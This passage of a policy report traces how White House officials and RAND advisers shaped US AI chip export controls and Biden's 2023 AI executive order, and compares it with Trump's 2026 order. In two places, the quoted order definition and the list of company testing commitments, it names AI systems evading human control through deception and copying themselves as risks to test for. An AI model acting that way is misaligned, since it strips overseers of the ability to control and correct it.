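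He also acknowledged that the development of language models was a big focus inside government, but that the administration sold the rule by citing nuclear modelling and weapons design because people understood them more easily. He conceded that weapons modelling needs too few chips for export controls to affect it much. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said publicly that the rule was meant to keep sensitive technology from China's armed forces and its intelligence and security services. Buchanan maintains that this military case was true and was enough to justify the rule, even for someone who expected little from AI.

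The public case for the controls differed from the private one, which is good evidence that this group influenced them. Few officials in 2022 cared about language models, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. The accounts come from people with a reason to claim credit, and Chhabra now works for Anthropic, which supports the controls. But Buchanan also admitted that he pushed for the most aggressive version throughout and did not get it.

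### Other explanations

Washington was already moving towards tougher controls. The first Trump administration had restricted the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, and in 2020 it required licences for chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment. Khan cited that rule as proof that the method worked, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had complied. The blacklist that BIS built on had included some of the 28 Chinese organisations since February 2015, under Obama, because of supercomputers that officials linked to nuclear weapons work.

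Congress had passed the law behind the rule in 2018 and told the Commerce Department to list new technologies that needed control. NSCAI complained in March 2021 that the department had not yet listed any, and both parties criticized the delay. In June 2021 a White House supply chain review recommended export controls on chipmaking equipment, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Khan and Chhabra were in government by then, but so were many other people who wanted the same controls.

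The Pentagon also had a say. It sits with Commerce, State and Energy on the committee that runs the Entity List, and all four departments approved the tighter terms for the 28 organisations. Estevez had made his career at the Pentagon, not at a think tank. The list of deposition machines, which specifies wafer temperatures and chamber pressures, is the work of specialists. BIS named Eileen Albanese, the head of its national security controls office, as the contact for technical questions.

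Some version of the tool controls would therefore probably have come anyway. But the ban on AI chips for all Chinese buyers depended more than any other part of the rule on who was in the White House. Published advice from CSET and the commission pointed away from such a ban, and earlier controls had mostly singled out particular companies. The ban came more from what those White House officials believed in office than from anything their think tank had recommended.

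### From the 2022 rule to the AI diffusion rule

Nvidia soon got around the chip limits by selling China a version of the A100 with a slower data rate. Gregory Allen, by then at a think tank, wrote in a paper for CSIS (2025) that BIS judged such chips to have "nearly comparable" value for training AI. BIS closed the loophole in October 2023. Buchanan said he would have liked to use the 2023 measure, which accounts for performance density, from the start.

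Allen's CSIS paper *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* came out days after the 2022 controls, so it cannot have shaped them, though he is often associated with them because of it. He had left the Pentagon months earlier. The paper did shape how others understood the policy. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* takes its list of the administration's goals from Allen, which were to deny China high-end chips, the tools to make them and the parts to build those tools. Buchanan attributes the 2023 changes to a technical parameter that the team had got wrong, and does not mention Allen.

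BIS tightened the controls again in December 2024 by adding high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Buchanan thought this was two years late.

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was separate from the October 2022 controls and much broader. The 2022 rule restricted AI chip exports to China, and the government later extended the restrictions to a few other countries under arms embargoes. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the January 2025 restrictions applied in some form to all but 18 countries, partly because smugglers were getting chips into China through third countries. The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule that May. The withdrawal did not cancel the October 2022 controls, though some press accounts confuse the two.

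Khan's time as the Commerce Secretary's AI adviser may have overlapped with the December 2024 and diffusion rules, but without the dates of his tenure, his part in them is guesswork. The diffusion rule set a worldwide limit that the United States imposed alone, whereas in his CSET papers he had advised against unilateral controls wherever a buyer could find another supplier.

### After the officials left

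The chip ban weakened after the people in office left, as would be expected if it depended on them. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip the company had designed to fit under the limits, in return for 15% of the revenue. That December the president agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200, which is far above the 2022 thresholds, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

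The controls on chipmaking equipment have lasted better. In March 2025 the administration blacklisted dozens more Chinese organisations, and Buchanan noted that its AI action plan called for tighter controls on the equipment. American Action Forum reviews several bills in Congress that would extend the controls, including the MATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. Khan had flagged remote access in 2021, which lets a Chinese company rent time on a restricted chip in a foreign data centre without importing anything. CNAS (2026) supported foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment and called the diplomatic harm "real but justified". Buchanan now thinks a bolder 2022 rule would have included such provisions.

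The half of the policy with wide support survived, but the half that the White House group had pushed further than the think tanks had did not survive. This is an imperfect test of the staff's effect, because the president changed at the same time. Trump might have allowed the H200 sales even if Chhabra had still been at the NSC.

Commerce's controls on Anthropic's models came in June 2026, long after Biden's team had left, but they had a precedent in the diffusion rule. That rule included a control on the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

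### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Critics argue that the policy backfired. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, says the government gave Chinese companies a reason to replace American suppliers, and a market to sell to, by shutting those suppliers out. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* similarly argues that the controls "turbocharged" China's effort to do without American equipment, and that US toolmakers lost revenue that pays for research.

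Supporters of the controls reply that China had decided long before to make its own chips. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, dates the state's funding drive to 2014. Chhabra thinks the actions against ZTE and Huawei settled China's decision, and that China buys foreign technology only until it can make its own. He would rather ask where China would be today if it had the chips as well as the engineers and the electricity.

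The evidence so far suggests that the controls on chipmaking tools have worked better than those on chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* finds that the tool restrictions significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking, but that the chip restrictions did not stop Chinese labs from building highly competitive models. The chip restrictions may still make it harder to run those models at scale. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. David Feith, the former Trump NSC official, wrote for the Hudson Institute that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

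These figures show that China is behind, but not how far behind it would have been without the controls. The record is mixed even on chipmaking tools. Buchanan's interviewer pointed to a chart in which exports of these tools to China doubled after the controls began.

Both sides can be right, since the controls may have increased China's determination while reducing what it could do. But the supporters' reply overlooks the effect of lost chip sales on Chinese spending. Khan wrote in 2021 that private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on US and allied chips, while state subsidies for China's own industry were about $15 billion a year. A ban on chip sales pushes some of that private spending towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers, even if Beijing decided to support them long ago. ITIF praises the Biden administration for getting Japan and the Netherlands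 to restrict advanced chipmaking equipment, as Khan had recommended at CSET.

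## What the moves changed in the 2023 AI executive order

Former CSET researchers worked on the chip controls as White House officials, but the argument over the executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 is mostly about people who had already left the White House. Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott moved from there to RAND in 2022, and the following year RAND staff advised the administration on the order and reportedly drafted some of it. They advised mainly on section 4, and the final text was much milder than Alstott's public recommendations.

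### What section 4 required

Section 4 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on safety and security, fills about a quarter of the order's pages in the Federal Register. The dispute is mainly about section 4.2, which required the Commerce Secretary to make certain companies report to the government.

The duty fell on any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The order defined this as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The company had to report:

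- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from attack
- who held the model's weights, and how it kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour

Nothing in section 4.2 let the government block a release.

Until Commerce worked out a better test, the order covered models based on the total computing power used to train them. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Alstott described 10²⁶ as several times more than any AI system had used by September 2023.

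Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if it was in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in under twelve days.

An executive order cannot create new law, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The free-market Mercatus Center argues that this was an overreach because the Act is for shortages of physical goods and gave Biden no general power to regulate AI.

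### What RAND did, in order of date

Alstott first took a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to Congress. On 19 April 2023 he emailed it to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up, and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he told the recipients that it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final. Matheny also recommended licensing that year, to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

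The email shows that Alstott was promoting new rules six months before the order, sometimes without officials asking him to. It is weak evidence about the order, which contains no licensing scheme.

On 19 September, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Gregory Allen of CSIS and Dewey Murdick of CSET (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), he warned that existing AI models could already help non-state groups carry out biological attacks, and made six recommendations.

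In October, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and "a key executive action" due from the White House the following week, the Washington Examiner reported.

Politico went further in mid-December, reporting that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz described both accounts in his September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published.

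RAND gave a slightly different description a year later. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. This is consistent with Matheny's October remark if he was speaking for RAND rather than about himself.

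RAND agrees that it contributed to the order, but it is unclear how much it wrote and whether the ideas started with RAND or with the White House. The drafts, which are not public, would probably answer both questions. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role and name everyone who had worked on the order. If RAND replied, its answer is not public either.

### Did the order capture all six recommendations?

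Cruz told Matheny that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The two texts can be compared directly.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters must report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Owners report them. Commerce is to propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Partly matched |
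| Developers of powerful models, perhaps those above 10²⁶ operations, must keep them secure | Same threshold, but developers only have to report their security measures | Partly matched |
| Independent assessors examine these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report their own test results | Absent |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing | Absent |
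| Companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, must check their customers | A framework encourages customer screening. Federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it | Partly matched |
| Suppliers must screen synthetic DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for pathogens | The same framework covers screening, with no set length | Partly matched |

The order contains none of the six recommendations in full. On a generous reading, the test results partly match the third. But Alstott compared his assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, which can block a launch, and receiving test reports does not give an agency that kind of power.

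Cruz was right that the order took up most of the subjects Alstott had raised, but it mostly turned the requirements he wanted into reports or conditions on research money. This change may be weak evidence of what the White House thought of his ideas, since a licensing scheme would almost certainly have needed an act of Congress.

The numbers are a better test than the subjects of whether the order drew on Alstott's testimony, and the evidence is mixed. The 10²⁶ threshold is the same in both, but the cluster threshold did not come from the testimony. For clusters, Alstott suggested more than 10,000 advanced chips as an example. Ten thousand of Nvidia's A100s could perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 16-bit precision, roughly a thirtieth of the order's threshold, and the same number of newer H100s could reach about a tenth.

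In his letter, Cruz also wrongly describes Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic, a seat Matheny had given up nine months earlier. He says the order covered every company even considering an AI model, but the reporting duties applied only above the thresholds. His claims that RAND helped the administration censor social media are based on separate research contracts and are irrelevant to who wrote section 4.

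### Where else the text could have come from

Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing. By then the White House had been working on the order for at least two months, since it had announced on 21 July that it was developing one, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). He may have been telling senators what he had already told the White House in private. He may equally have known what was in the draft and endorsed it, or he and the drafters may have used the same sources.

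There is good evidence of a shared source. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) had already suggested 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold. It also listed dangers that could justify regulation, including "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition of a dual-use model includes "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". No phrase in Alstott's testimony matches the order's wording as closely. The paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and CNAS, but nobody from RAND.

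The other likely source is the set of voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies the same month. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to test their models for four dangers, besides societal risks such as bias:

1. making it easier to develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons
2. finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
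3. using tools, including to control physical systems
4. copying themselves

Section 4.2 requires test results on nearly the same four subjects as the companies' earlier commitments, in the same order. The companies had also promised to protect their model weights and publish safety evaluations. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, so a duty to report test results would probably have followed even without RAND.

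There is a stronger case that RAND influenced the order's reporting requirement for computing clusters and its attention to synthetic DNA, because the commitments mention neither. On DNA screening, though, government guidance already existed, and the order told officials to build on it. Two of the most unusual features of section 4, the use of the Defense Production Act and the separate threshold for biological models, are not in the testimony. They could have been in RAND's drafts, but there is no public evidence of that.

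### The officials who received the advice

Only officials could put wording suggested by RAND in front of the president. Matheny's former colleagues Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra were still on the White House's AI staff, which must have made it easier for RAND's advice to be heard.

It also makes RAND's effect harder to separate from other influences. Buchanan had worked on AI and security for years and may well have wanted the same provisions without any advice. The hiring records and his reply to the Washington Examiner do not describe his work on the order. Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security each had to carry out parts of section 4, and departments normally review an order like this before the president signs it, so their staff probably changed the text too.

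Most of the order is outside this dispute. Its opening principles cover collective bargaining, discrimination in hiring and housing, and dominant companies that use their chips, data or cloud services to disadvantage competitors. Cruz's letter offers no evidence that RAND shaped any of this. One principle cites the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Suresh Venkatasubramanian co-wrote. He feared that talk of catastrophe would crowd out other harms, but that did not happen in this order. However, the principles bound federal agencies, while section 4.2 put duties on companies.

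### Was RAND running an influence operation?

An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone from technical assistance to an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions, rather than helping officials with their own priorities. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, repeated the charge and tied it to Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND. Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often treats advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

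Some RAND employees were uneasy as well. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter behind the story. Bordelon had obtained a recording of a meeting where staff raised concerns about RAND's AI work. Some feared that it was being used to put the movement's ideas into policy. Bordelon did not think it unusual for former officials at a think tank to stay close to the White House. He was more troubled by the money. He said it came with few conditions beyond a subject to study, but it made researchers who doubted the catastrophe arguments reluctant to say so publicly. He also said that even critics thought most of the people involved were sincere.

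Sella Nevo, who runs a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technologies, told VentureBeat that RAND's job for decades had been to give policymakers research and analysis. He said his centre had not been directly involved in the order or known about it, and pointed out that the provisions on securing model weights were already in the July commitments.

Nevo is right that advising government is RAND's ordinary business, and it doesn't become improper because the adviser used to work in government. His answer doesn't address the researcher's point about who set the priorities. Alstott's licensing proposal suggests that RAND staff sometimes brought their own. But the order left out licensing, the priority they promoted most openly in 2023, so if this was an influence operation, it failed to get what it had asked for.

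The claim that the funders' companies stood to gain is also weaker for this order than for a licensing law. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. The order's reporting duties, by contrast, fell mainly on the largest developers and spared smaller ones. The companies also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to license advanced AI, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed the idea because it "looks like picking winners".

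### Revocation and a partial return

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. By May 2026 his administration was considering oversight broadly similar to Biden's, Fortune (2026) reported. An early outline of a new order gave the government 90 days to assess the most advanced models. David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lobbied Trump not to sign, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the assessment period to at most 30 days and ruled out mandatory licensing. This result was more favourable to industry, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026).

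The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) differs from Biden's section 4.2 on most points:

| | Biden's order, section 4.2 | Trump's order, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Which models | Initially, those above a computing threshold | Those the National Security Agency selects with a classified test of cyber abilities |
| What the government gets | Reports, including test results | Access to the model itself |
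| When | From the planning of training onwards | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Main dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers stay out or 30 days proves too short. The agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right were still asking the White House to publish the framework, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *In the News*.

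Trump's order is closer than Biden's order to Alstott's testimony in one respect. Alstott wanted someone other than the developer to examine a model before its release. Biden's order relied on the developer's own results, while Trump's order lets government testers examine the model if the company agrees.

An administration that had recruited its main AI advisers from Silicon Valley came to support early government access to models, so the idea does not depend on having people from CSET or RAND in the White House or advising it. The models had also changed by then. That summer the government made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, which would have been hard to imagine in 2023.

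Trump's order did not restore the compulsory reports, the computing thresholds or the attention to biological weapons. If Biden's staff and their advisers at RAND made a lasting difference anywhere, it should have been in those provisions, which lasted less than fifteen months. As with the chip ban, though, their removal is weak evidence that particular people were behind them, because the president had changed and industry was also lobbying against stricter rules.
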